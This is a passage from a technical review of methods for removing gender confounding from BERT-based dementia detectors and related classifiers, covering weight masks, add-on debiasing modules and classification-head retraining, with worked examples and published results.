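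Fifteen per cent of the matrix equals the full rows of about 4,500 of the vocabulary's 30,000 tokens. The gender training on DementiaBank used transcripts from at most 98 healthy speakers, all describing the same drawing, who almost certainly used far fewer than 4,500 different tokens. A 15% mask would then delete the entire vector for nearly every word they used, including "boy", "cookie" and "reaching". The dementia classifier would be left with word positions and any words the healthy speakers had not used.

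A 5% mask is equivalent to the rows of about 1,500 tokens, which might still cover most of the words in these descriptions. The Carolinas interviews range over more subjects, so the mask may spare more of their words, but it would still concentrate on words that people used.

If this is what happened, the result is weak evidence about gender, because the mask would be removing most of the text and any classifier would do worse. A 15% mask would also have a different effect in the embeddings than in the layers. Every token passes through all the weights of a layer, so a 15% mask there removes 15% of the weights that process it. In the embeddings, the same percentage could erase a word's entire embedding.

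One could test this explanation by counting how many rows the mask deletes completely, or by applying the threshold within each row, so that every word loses 15% of its vector.

### Later work by the same group

Sheng and colleagues tested one model, BERT-base, on two small corpora, and they did not compare ranking weights by update size with other ways of ranking them. They note that the Extended Confounding Filter scales badly because it requires new training at each depth. The Dual Filter needs only two rounds of fine-tuning, which may be why the group's later benchmark includes it and leaves out the layer-by-layer method.

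That benchmark, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to a replication. It compared many methods for handling confounding shift on three larger data sets, with between 4,405 and 51,847 texts each. The tasks were to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, predict deaths in hospital and detect hate speech, and the confounder was the source of the text. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed this. The benchmark kept texts from the same subject in the same split, which removes one of the main doubts about the dementia experiments.

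Their measure was accuracy in whichever group the classifier handled worst, averaged here over the three data sets:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy under reversed shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 |
| Dual Filter | 0.58 |
| Repeating examples to balance the training data | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples to balance the training data | 0.65 |

The difference of 0.01 between the Dual Filter and ordinary training is well within the variation between runs. The Dual Filter did slightly worse than ordinary training on the drug abuse data and the same on the hate speech data. Tan and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the confounder was an attribute such as sex or race. Balancing the training data helped consistently, but most more complex methods brought small, inconsistent gains.

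This is discouraging for weight masks in general, although it is only indirect evidence about the Extended Confounding Filter. The benchmark's main comparison also omits the false positive rate gap, so a mask could have made the errors more equal without improving accuracy in the worst group. Still, the balancing methods are a strong baseline, because they need the same gender labels as a mask but no decision about which layers to change. When they discard examples, their main drawback is the lost data, and a corpus with 29 transcripts from men with dementia is too small to lose any.

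The group has since tried a method that leaves all of a model's original weights unchanged. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) put 100 trainable vectors in front of the text. They trained these vectors on the task, worked out how the vectors would have to change to predict the confounder, and combined the two results to counteract the confounder. Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small text-generating transformer.

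They then measured two things that the experiments with masked BERT had not separated: whether a probe could still read the confounder from the model's final representation, and how much the average difference between the two groups affected the task score. The second measure is essentially the sum that gives the average score gap for a simple classification head.

For drug abuse and hate speech, the probe remained accurate across the range of strengths tested, while the effect on the score shrank at the extremes. The model could still represent the source of the text, but the source had less influence on the decision. For hospital deaths, where the confounder was the patient's sex, both measures fell together, which suggests that the method had weakened the information itself. The other two data sets were in between. *When Prompts Interact* treats these patterns as consistent with two mechanisms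 and does not claim to have identified either.

The masks could have narrowed the gaps in the dementia experiments by removing gender from the representation, or only by making the decision less dependent on it. Sheng and colleagues did not train a probe on the masked BERT models, so their results don't show which happened.

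## Weights that serve both the task and the attribute

The Extended Confounding Filter removes the weights that change most when the model learns gender, even if the model also needs them to detect dementia. Sheng and colleagues call this overlap entanglement, meaning that the same weights change most when a model learns the task and when it learns the protected attribute.

### The Dual Filter

Their second method, the Dual Filter, takes both kinds of training into account:

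1. Make two copies of the pre-trained BERT-base. Fine-tune one to detect dementia and the other to predict gender, using only healthy speakers for gender.
2. Record how far each weight moved in each copy. Leave out the classification head, since the two copies train it for different labels.
3. List the k% of weights that moved most in each copy.
4. Build a mask from the two lists, and set the masked weights to zero in the dementia model.

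The Extended Confounding Filter masks a fixed percentage of the weights in every matrix. The Dual Filter ranks weights across the whole network, so a layer that hardly responds to gender can keep nearly all its weights.

The mask can be built in three ways. The intersection mask removes weights that are on both the gender list and the dementia list. The difference mask removes weights that are on the gender list but not on the dementia list. The union mask combines the two, so it removes every weight on the gender list. None of the masks removes weights that are only on the dementia list.

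Here are the three masks for ten weights with invented movements and k = 40%, so that each list has four weights:

| Weight | Movement, dementia | Movement, gender | On which lists | Masks that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | neither | none |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | dementia | none |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | both | intersection, union |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | neither | none |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | both | intersection, union |
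| 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | neither | none |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | gender | difference, union |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | dementia | none |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | neither | none |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | gender | difference, union |

Raising k to 50% adds weight 10 to the dementia list and weight 8 to the gender list. The intersection mask then covers four weights (3, 5, 8 and 10) and the difference mask only one (7). In BERT, too, the intersection mask keeps growing with k, while the difference mask is largest at a k of about 40% and then shrinks. If the two rankings were unrelated, the difference mask would cover a share k(1 − k) of the weights, which is largest at 50%. The earlier peak suggests that the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

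There is a case for deleting the shared weights, even though the task also uses them. If the model picked up a gender shortcut while learning to detect dementia, the shortcut must depend on weights that this training changed. The weights that are only on the gender list changed less during that training, so they are less likely to hold the shortcut.

### Results on DementiaBank

With α = 0.2 in training, an intersection mask covering 10% of the weights lowered AUPRC only from 0.82 to 0.80 and reduced the false positive rate gap from 0.22 to 0.03. That reduction is large, but the test set at this setting has only 12 or 13 healthy women.

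It is also one of about 180 results for each training setting, because Sheng and colleagues tried every whole value of k from 0 to 60 with each of the three masks. They report that the gap narrowed without much loss of AUPRC in certain ranges of mask size. With this many masked models and such a small test set, some would look good by luck, so a developer would have to choose k and the type of mask using other data.

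The intersection and difference masks preserved AUPRC better than the Extended Confounding Filter. The union mask did about as well as the filter or slightly worse. Sheng and colleagues conclude that it is harmful to remove all gender-related weights without considering their link to dementia.

The union mask may be more damaging for a simpler reason. The comparison uses masks that remove the same number of weights, so the three masks need different values of k. To remove 10% of the weights, the union mask takes the top 10% of the gender list. The intersection mask has to go further down both lists, to about the top 32% if the rankings are unrelated (0.32² is about 0.10). The union mask therefore removes weights that moved more in the gender training, and this alone could explain the greater damage.

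The intersection mask removes weights that moved a lot while the model was learning to detect dementia, so it is surprising that deleting 10% of the network this way lowered AUPRC by only 0.02. The remaining weights may compensate, or movement may be a poor guide to importance, as the studies of skill localisation suggest. The test data may also have hidden some of the damage, because they reverse the link between gender and dementia. Losing the gender shortcut therefore raises AUPRC, which can offset the effect of losing useful knowledge.

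### Overlap at each depth

Sheng and colleagues also measured entanglement directly. For each matrix in each layer, they took the 15% of weights that moved most in the dementia training (U) and the 15% that moved most in the gender training (V), and calculated the Jaccard index:

J(U, V) = |U ∩ V| / |U ∪ V|

The Jaccard index is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the ten-weight example with k = 40%, it is 2/6, or 0.33. Two unrelated sets, each containing 15% of the weights, would share 15% of their members, for an index of 0.08. An index of 0.4, about where the scales of the paper's charts end, would mean that the sets share 57% of their members.

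In the lower layers, the overlap was concentrated in the attention matrices, especially W_V and W_O, which determine what information a token passes on. In the higher layers, overlap in the feed-forward matrices increased, with a jump at layer 12. Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model stores information throughout the network, in places that vary from layer to layer.

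This counts against Confounder Filtering's premise that the task and the confounder mostly use different weights. However, that premise concerned the top of the network, and the Jaccard analysis leaves out the classification head. Where the overlap is above chance, a mask aimed at gender removes more of the weights that changed most for dementia than a random mask of the same size would.

However, the overlap poorly predicts how much masking harms task performance. It jumps at layer 12, yet the Extended Confounding Filter could mask the upper layers with little effect on dementia detection. If the shared weights were essential to the task, masking layer 12 should have made detection much worse.

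The overlap may have little to do with gender. Sheng and colleagues found similar patterns at every α, including α = 1, where the training data contain no gender shortcut. Both copies start from the same weights and train on the same kind of transcript. Some weights may change a lot during any fine-tuning, for instance because they receive large inputs from most texts.

A third copy of BERT, trained on labels assigned by coin flip, would test this. If the weights that changed most in that copy overlapped with the dementia list as much as the gender list does, the Jaccard index would mostly be measuring how easily weights change during training.

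### Training a mask to keep the two apart

Researchers had been training masks directly, without ranking weights by movement, for several years before the Dual Filter. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) left BERT's pre-trained weights unchanged and learned two masks for its last six layers. In one experiment, the first mask was meant to produce a representation of whether a tweet is toxic, and the second a representation of its author's race.

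Their loss function, the quantity that training minimises, has three parts:

L = λ_trp L_trp + λ_ovl L_ovl + λ_cls L_cls

The λ's set how much each term counts. L_trp compares tweets in sets of three. For the toxicity mask, it is low when a tweet's representation is close to that of an equally toxic tweet by someone of a different race, and far from that of a tweet that matches it in race but not in toxicity. For the race mask, race and toxicity swap roles. L_cls is the ordinary classification error for each label. L_ovl counts the weights that both masks keep, so training penalises this overlap.

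A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so training cannot adjust it in small steps. Zhang and colleagues gave every weight a continuous score and kept the weights that scored above a threshold. They updated the scores as if the threshold were not there.

In the training data, 85% of the tweets by Black authors were toxic and 15% of those by white authors. The test data had no such link. A probe then tried to read the author's race from the toxicity representation, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

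| Method | Toxicity accuracy | Race probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial training | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Learned weight mask | 70.4% | 59.8% |

The mask also reduced the differences between Black and white authors in true positive and true negative rates. It was less successful on film reviews, where the task was sentiment and the attribute was genre. Accuracy was slightly higher than with fine-tuning, but the probe still identified the genre 72.0% of the time, down from 85.5%.

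BERT contains a set of weights that can detect toxicity while revealing fairly little about race. But Zhang and colleagues found it by penalising overlap between the task and attribute masks, and both masks still share the embeddings and the six lower layers. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty to keep the two sets of weights separate.

A recent successor, *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), separates task and attribute information by attaching small trainable networks called adapters to pre-trained transformers. The adapters learn one embedding for the task and another for the protected attribute, and a constraint pushes the two to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles. FairNVT adds random noise to the attribute embedding before combining it with the task embedding. Select-Additive Learning, the ancestor of Confounder Filtering, also relied on noise. On three vision and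 language data sets, Tang and colleagues report less accurate probes and smaller fairness gaps, with competitive task performance.

### Small modules that counteract the attribute

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, added small corrections to the weights instead of deleting any. Their method, ModDiffy, learns a sparse set of changes δ and runs the model with weights θ + δ. Leaving out δ brings back the original model. The loss for δ again has three parts:

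L = L_task + L_debias + L_0

L_task keeps the model accurate. L_0 penalises every non-zero entry in δ, and a final pruning step limits these entries to 1% of BERT-base's parameters. The main version of L_debias uses an adversary, a small classifier that is trained to predict the attribute from the model's final representation. Training changes δ at the same time to make the adversary fail.

The Dual Filter uses a ranking to find weights that help a model learn gender, then deletes them without first testing the effect. With this objective, ModDiffy tests the effect of its changes throughout training and keeps adjusting them, so it can change an entangled weight slightly if deleting it would hurt task performance.

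ConGater, from the same research group, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, placed a small network after each transformer layer. It multiplies every number in the layer's output by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

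The network computes x from the layer's output, so the gates, unlike a weight mask, depend on the input. The user sets ω. Every gate is 1 at ω = 0, so nothing changes, and the gates have their full effect at ω = 1. In one example, the model classified a female physician's biography as a nurse's at ω = 0, and raising ω changed the probabilities of the two occupations.

Both groups of authors tested their methods on predicting occupations from biographies, with gender as the attribute, and on detecting hate speech in tweets, with dialect as a stand-in for race. These are the results for BERT-base, with adversarial training for both methods:

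| Model | Occupation accuracy | Gender probe | Hate speech accuracy | Dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauzenberger and colleagues: ordinary fine-tuning | 84.1% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ModDiffy, trained alongside the task | 84.2% | 53.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| ModDiffy, added afterwards | 84.5% | 61.6% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
| Masoudian and colleagues: ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 67.3% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
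| ConGater at ω = 1 | 85.0% | 58.7% | 81.0% | 67.5% |

(The two papers' probe figures are not quite comparable, because Hauzenberger and colleagues report the best of five probes and Masoudian and colleagues the average.)

Task accuracy hardly changed, so in these models the attribute was at least partly separable from the task. Masoudian and colleagues saw a larger loss in some tests with BERT-Mini, a much smaller model. Its accuracy at predicting whether a tweet mentions another user fell from 91.5% to 90.2% when they removed gender. They suggest that task and attribute may be intertwined in such a small network. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT-Mini's accuracy on hate speech rose from 79.9% to 81.9% with ConGater.

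ModDiffy needed very few changes in some cases. The table shows what percentage of the weights it changed in selected parts of BERT-base:

| Part | Gender, biographies | Gender, tweets | Age, tweets | Dialect, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 7.00% | 0.92% |
| Layer 9 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.18% |
| Layer 6 | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Layer 3 | 0.56% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.08% |
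| Embeddings | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Whole model | 0.27% | 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.18% |

For gender in tweets, 0.01% is about 11,000 weights. Which layers changed depended on the attribute and the data. Age and dialect mostly required changes in the upper layers, while gender in biographies required somewhat more changes in the lower ones.

When Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, the resulting subnetworks had few weights in common. Many different sets of changes can apparently hide the same attribute, so it would be a mistake to call the changed weights the model's gender or age weights.

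Subnetworks aimed at one attribute also affected another. In the version trained alongside the task, a subnetwork aimed only at gender reduced the accuracy of a probe for age from 53.6% to 32.2%. The subnetwork aimed at age reduced it to 30.1%, where chance is 20% for the five age groups. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the gender subnetwork's effect on age to a correlation between age and gender in the data.

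### The methods compared on dementia

Sheng and colleagues compared their two methods, the Extended Confounding Filter and the Dual Filter, with two add-on modules, ModDiffy and ConGater, and with the original Confounder Filtering, which masks only the classification head. They trained at α = 3, tested at α = 1/3, and plotted AUPRC against the false positive rate gap. Both of their methods did better than the other three. The Extended Confounding Filter had the best trade-off on the Carolinas Conversation Collection, and the Dual Filter's difference mask had the best on DementiaBank.

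These results are hard to turn into a general ranking because the best mask differs between the two corpora, and the comparison covers only one arbitrarily chosen α, with about 19 healthy men in the test set. On DementiaBank, the best mask was not the intersection mask, which gave the striking result at α = 0.2.

The conditions were probably unfavourable to the add-on modules too. Sheng and colleagues varied one parameter for each and left the rest at their defaults. The modules' developers had trained them on tens or hundreds of thousands of texts, whereas Sheng and colleagues used 480 examples, many of them duplicates. ModDiffy and ConGater also train against an adversary that predicts the attribute from the representation. This is a different goal from equalising false positive rates, and a method could achieve either one without the other.

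### Adjusting shared weights instead of deleting them

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the problem of shared weights more directly in *SWiFT*, though in convolutional networks for medical images rather than transformers. They argue that pruning, which permanently deletes weights, often removes features needed for diagnosis along with the bias.

SWiFT gives each weight two importance scores. The first measures how much a small change in the weight affects the model's prediction error, and the second measures how much it affects the gap in error rates between the groups. SWiFT computes both from squared gradients of the trained model. The second score avoids a weakness of ranking by movement because it measures unfairness in the model's actual decisions rather than how useful the weight would be for learning gender.

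The mask value is then

M = tanh(bias importance / prediction importance)

after rescaling both scores within each layer. M multiplies the weight's updates while the network trains on a small balanced data set to be both accurate and fair. A weight with scores of 0.6 for bias and 0.2 for prediction gets M = 0.995 and can change almost freely. With scores of 0.2 and 0.6, M is 0.32, so the weight changes slowly. An entangled weight with 0.6 for both gets 0.76. SWiFT neither deletes it nor protects it fully, and training decides where it ends up. (In the classification head, SWiFT does reset weights with high mask values to zero, but then trains it again.)

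Yan and colleagues also ran the control that the dementia experiments lack, a random mask. These are their results for detecting melanoma in a new set of skin images, with skin tone as the attribute. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.586 | 0.159 |
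| Pruning with FairPrune | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| Pruning with DiffPrune | 0.589 | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning with a random mask | 0.615 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuning with a zero-or-one mask | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Fine-tuning with SWiFT's mask | 0.668 | 0.096 |

The random mask reduced the fairness gap about half as much as SWiFT did. It also reduced the gap about as much as the two pruning methods, which delete weights according to their contribution to bias, and it had a higher AUC. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the network readjust on balanced data, whichever weights were free to change. Choosing the weights carefully also helped, especially with AUC. SWiFT reduced the gap more than the zero-or-one mask did, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

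## Can a change to the classification head ever be enough?

Readjusting on balanced data accounted for much of SWiFT's benefit. Readjusting only the classification head takes little compute and leaves the encoder unchanged, but whether it is enough depends on what the developer wants to achieve.

### Three goals

1. Equal predictions: on data like the test set, the classifier treats the groups alike by some measure, such as the false positive rate gap.
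2. A clean representation: nobody can work out the protected attribute from the numbers that enter the classification head.
3. Lasting fairness: the predictions stay equal after someone trains a new classification head on the same encoder, or after the population changes.

If the representation is statistically independent of gender, any classifier that receives only the representation must flag the same share of women as of men, which is statistical parity. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that equalized odds instead requires the representation to be independent of gender among people with the condition, and separately among people without it.

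These two kinds of independence conflict when dementia is more common in one group. A representation that is fully independent of gender then cannot identify dementia perfectly, for the same reason that a classifier satisfying statistical parity cannot be perfect.

A classifier can make equal predictions from a representation that contains a lot of gender information, as long as that information has no net effect on its decisions, so equal predictions do not show that the information is absent.

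### The argument against stopping at the classification head

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The representation contains the protected attribute.
2. Changing the classification head does not change the representation.
3. If the representation contains the attribute, the attribute affects the decision.

The conclusion is that the attribute still affects the decision after any change to the classification head.

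The first premise is empirical and usually true. In the ModDiffy experiments, for example, a probe identified the dialect of a tweet from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT with 93% accuracy. The second premise is true by definition. Together they show that no change to the classification head can produce a clean representation.

When the goal is equal predictions, the argument also needs the third premise. That premise is false because the classification head computes a weighted sum, in which an attribute's contributions can cancel out.

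Lasting fairness is an intermediate case. It depends only on whether a new classification head would use gender, whatever the current one does. A new head is likely to use gender if gender correlates with the label in its training data.

### A mask can fail where retraining succeeds

Suppose the encoder represents each person by two numbers, (t + g, t + 0.5g), where t is the evidence of dementia and g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A score above zero means "dementia". Take a healthy woman and a healthy man who both have t = −0.3:

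| Weights | Score | Healthy woman | Healthy man |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 2t + 1.5g | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| (0, 1), first weight masked | t + 0.5g | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| (1, 0), second weight masked | t + g | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| (−1, 2), retrained | t | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The original classifier wrongly flags the woman, and so does each masked version. Masking both weights would remove gender from the score, but also the evidence of dementia. The weights (−1, 2) make the score exactly t, so gender has no effect on it.

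The mask fails because both numbers contain gender information and a mask can only keep or delete each weight. Cancelling that information requires making one weight negative and the other larger. This may be one reason that masking the classification head alone was insufficient in BERT, as Sheng and colleagues found.

However, the representation still contains gender. Twice the first number minus twice the second is exactly g, so a new classification head with weights (2, −2) would identify gender perfectly. The retrained classifier makes equal predictions, but nothing prevents later retraining on biased data from making it use gender.

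The same reasoning works with more numbers. Write the representation as

h = t·a + g·b

where a and b are lists of numbers giving the direction of the task signal and the direction of the attribute. The classification head needs weights w with

w · b = 0 and w · a ≠ 0.

Such weights exist unless a is a multiple of b. In BERT-base, w has 768 entries for each label, and the condition w · b = 0 rules out only one direction, so there is usually plenty of choice. (Projecting the final representation so that it loses direction b has the same effect on the scores.)

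### When retraining fails too

If the representation is (t + g, 2t + 2g), the task signal t and gender g lie along the same direction, so every choice of weights in the classification head gives a multiple of t + g. The head can't use the task signal without also using gender, so only a change to the encoder can help.

Nearly parallel directions are also a problem. For the representation (t + g, t + 0.9g), the weights (−9, 10) give exactly t. But real representations are noisy, and large weights amplify the noise. If each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(9² + 10²), or about 13.5, compared with √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, in the original example. The classifier would be fair on average but much less accurate.

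Equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. If the scores of healthy women vary more than those of healthy men, a larger share of the women may score above the threshold even though the averages match. A head that computes a single weighted sum cannot always correct this difference.

Retraining also fails if the encoder learned only the shortcut, because there is then no t to recover. It fails too if the developer reuses the original biased data and the original objective, because gender still helps predict the label in that data. The developer has to change the data or the objective as well as the weights.

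### Fine-tuning the classification head for fairness

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) changed both in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to predict whether celebrities in photos from the CelebA data set have blond hair. The protected attribute was gender, and blond men make up about 1% of the images.

They first trained the whole network in the ordinary way. Then they froze everything except the last layer (the classification head), replaced that layer with a new one, and trained it on 6,276 images with equal numbers of blond women, blond men, other women and other men. They also added a fairness penalty, so that training minimised

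prediction error + λ (false positive rate gap + false negative rate gap)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are their results, averaged over twenty runs. The gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between women and men:

| What they trained | Gap, training data | Gap, test data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
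| Classification head, unbalanced data | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Classification head, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Classification head, unbalanced data, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Classification head, balanced data, with penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

When the whole network was trained, it classified every training image correctly. Its error rates on those images therefore did not differ between groups, so the fairness penalty had nothing to correct, and the unfairness appeared only on new images. A classification head trained on a frozen encoder has far fewer weights and could not fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty still had an effect.

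The result doesn't show that the classification head is the best place to intervene. The whole network was trained on the original, unbalanced images, while the best version of the classification head was trained on balanced ones. Mao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning one block of layers at a time, with balanced data and the penalty. Every block except the input layer worked, and the first block after the input usually did better than the others. The balanced data may therefore have mattered more than the choice of layer.

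Mao and colleagues also tested whether the encoder had learned hair colour at all. After ordinary training, the network classified only 27% of the worst group correctly. They then cut the hair out of the photos, put it on a grey background and retrained the classification head on 428 of these images. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 86%. The encoder evidently represented hair colour, though classifying hair on its own is easier than ignoring gender when the whole face is visible.

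In another experiment, the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of photos, and had no training on hair colour. Retraining the classification head on unbalanced data left a test gap of 0.412. With balanced data and the penalty, the gap was 0.062, and accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.1%. An encoder that has not been adjusted for fairness can apparently still support nearly equal predictions.

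### How much comes from the data?

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested a similar idea on BERT and a convolutional network. They retrained the classification head without a fairness penalty and measured worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of label and attribute.

One of their text data sets was CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the possible shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender, race or religion. The other was MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related and the shortcut is a negation word. (Both attributes are properties of the text, not of its author.)

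| Training | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, balanced labels | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Classification head retrained, unbalanced data | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classification head retrained, balanced labels | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Classification head retrained, balanced groups | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On CivilComments, balancing the labels worked almost as well as balancing the groups, and it doesn't require anyone to label the identities. On MultiNLI, the labels were already balanced, and retraining without group labels made the results worse.

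LaBonte and colleagues found a related result that puzzled them. They split a training set in two, trained the model on the larger part and retrained the classification head on the smaller part, with balanced labels in both. On three of four data sets, this beat training on the full set, even though both parts had the same imbalance between groups.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues largely resolved the puzzle in a follow-up, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the first training and for the retraining, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data.

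They also found that the earlier comparison had a weak baseline. It balanced the labels by sampling the rarer label more often, which works badly on CivilComments when training the whole model. Much of the jump from 61.4% to 80.4% therefore came from repairing damage that another balancing method would have avoided.

On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's classification head on data with a given balance produced about the same worst-group accuracy as training all of BERT on data with that balance. The encoder had already learned what it needed from unbalanced data. This is probably the best evidence on a transformer that changing the classification head can be enough for equal predictions, although worst-group accuracy is not the same as a fairness gap.

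It also fits the DeconDTN-Toolkit benchmark, where simple balancing beat most of the more complex methods. A developer who has group labels could try retraining the classification head on balanced data before masking anything. The Carolinas corpus has 29 transcripts from men with dementia, which might be too few to fit even the 768 weights per label reliably without a penalty on large weights.

### A new classification head can bring the bias back

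The main evidence against changing only the classification head comes from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They used RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and found consistent trends with another transformer, DeBERTa.

They fine-tuned the whole model on the original biographies or on one of three modified versions. The oversampled version repeated examples until each occupation had as many women as men, and the subsampled version discarded examples to reach the same balance. The scrubbed version left out first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

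The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a new classification head on the original, biased biographies. If fine-tuning had removed the bias from the encoder, the bias of the model with the new head should have stayed low.

Their main bias measure starts from the true positive rate gap in each occupation, meaning how much more often the model recognises women in that occupation than men. It is the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the model does better on people who fit the stereotype. They also measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the representation, using a compression score that is higher when gender is easier to extract:

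| Fine-tuning data | Gender compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to work, but retraining the classification head raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.70. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of debiasing superficial. The encoder still held gender information, and the new head used it.

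The scrubbed model showed the opposite pattern. Gender was much harder to extract from its representation, and retraining barely changed its bias. But scrubbing had done little to make its predictions more equal by this measure, though it did bring improvement on some others.

Only some of the bias returned in the subsampled model. Its sufficiency gap, which measures how much people who receive the same prediction differ by gender in their likelihood of having the predicted occupation, rose only from 1.22 to 1.32. The untreated model's gap was 9.70 after the same retraining.

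The experiment is a severe test of whether fairness lasts, because the new classification head learned from biased data with no precautions. It does not show that the subsampled model was unfair before retraining. A hospital that used that model without retraining it would have kept the lower figure.

Orgad and colleagues also provide evidence in favor of changing the classification head. They left the pre-trained RoBERTa encoder unchanged and trained only a classification head on the subsampled data. The correlation was 0.15, lower than in any of the fine-tuned models, even though gender was easier to extract from the unchanged encoder, which had a compression score of 10.12, than from any of theirs. However, a classifier can have smaller gaps merely because it is less accurate, so the comparison needs the accuracy of both models.

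Across the fine-tuned models, the compression score explained only 5% of the variation in the bias measure before the classification head was retrained, but 30% afterwards. So probing was a poor way to predict how fair the occupation classifier was, and a somewhat better way to predict how fair it would be with a new head.

The results were different for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training texts with the genders swapped, which reduced the performance difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. After retraining on the original data, the difference was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the untreated model, so much of the improvement had reached the encoder. Before retraining, compression also explained 82% of the variation in this difference.

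### Equal predictions can depend on the attribute

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that training a classifier for statistical parity, a fairness criterion, made it represent gender more clearly. They used convolutional networks (ResNet50 and MobileNetV3), so the result may not carry over to transformers unchanged.

ResNet50 was trained on 72 pairs of a task and a protected attribute from CelebA, with twelve strengths of a penalty on unequal predictions for each pair. A linear probe was then trained to predict the attribute from the last-layer representation. In 71 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether a person was labelled attractive, the probe's accuracy for gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

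The two-number example shows why this can happen. Suppose dementia is more common among the women, so their average t is 1 higher than the men's. The weights (−1, 2) give a score of t, so the classifier still flags more women. To equalise the average scores, the classification head can use the weights (−2, 3), which give t − 0.5g. This lowers every woman's score by 0.5 and raises every man's by 0.5. The correction depends on each person's gender, so it is more accurate when the encoder represents gender more clearly.

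Lohaus and colleagues built a method that does this openly. They trained one encoder with two classification heads, one for the task and one for the protected attribute, and combined their scores:

combined score = task score + a₁ × attribute score + a₂

Both scores are weighted sums of the same representation, so their combination is also a weighted sum. The two classification heads can merge into one with weights w_task + a₁w_attribute, and the finished network has the same architecture as an ordinary classifier.

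They then looked for values of a₁ and a₂ that reduced the disparity in predictions by 80%. This method succeeded on all eight tasks tested, whereas networks trained with the penalty succeeded on only one. After the joint training, adjusting the classification head was enough for statistical parity and more reliable than training the whole network to be fair. But the encoder had been trained on both tasks, so this is not quite the same as repairing an existing classifier.

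Equal predictions may depend on treating people differently by gender, which some developers cannot accept. In the fairest models for the attractiveness task, about 30% of people would have received a different decision if the network had given them the typical attribute score of the other gender. Retraining with a different random seed changed only about 7% of decisions. Lohaus and colleagues argue that such models treat people differently because of their gender and are likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States, where a 1991 law prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests.

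This objection applies to statistical parity much more than to equalized odds. If t depends only on whether a person has dementia, using t as the score already gives healthy women and healthy men the same false positive rate, and no correction for gender is needed.

### Protecting against a new classification head

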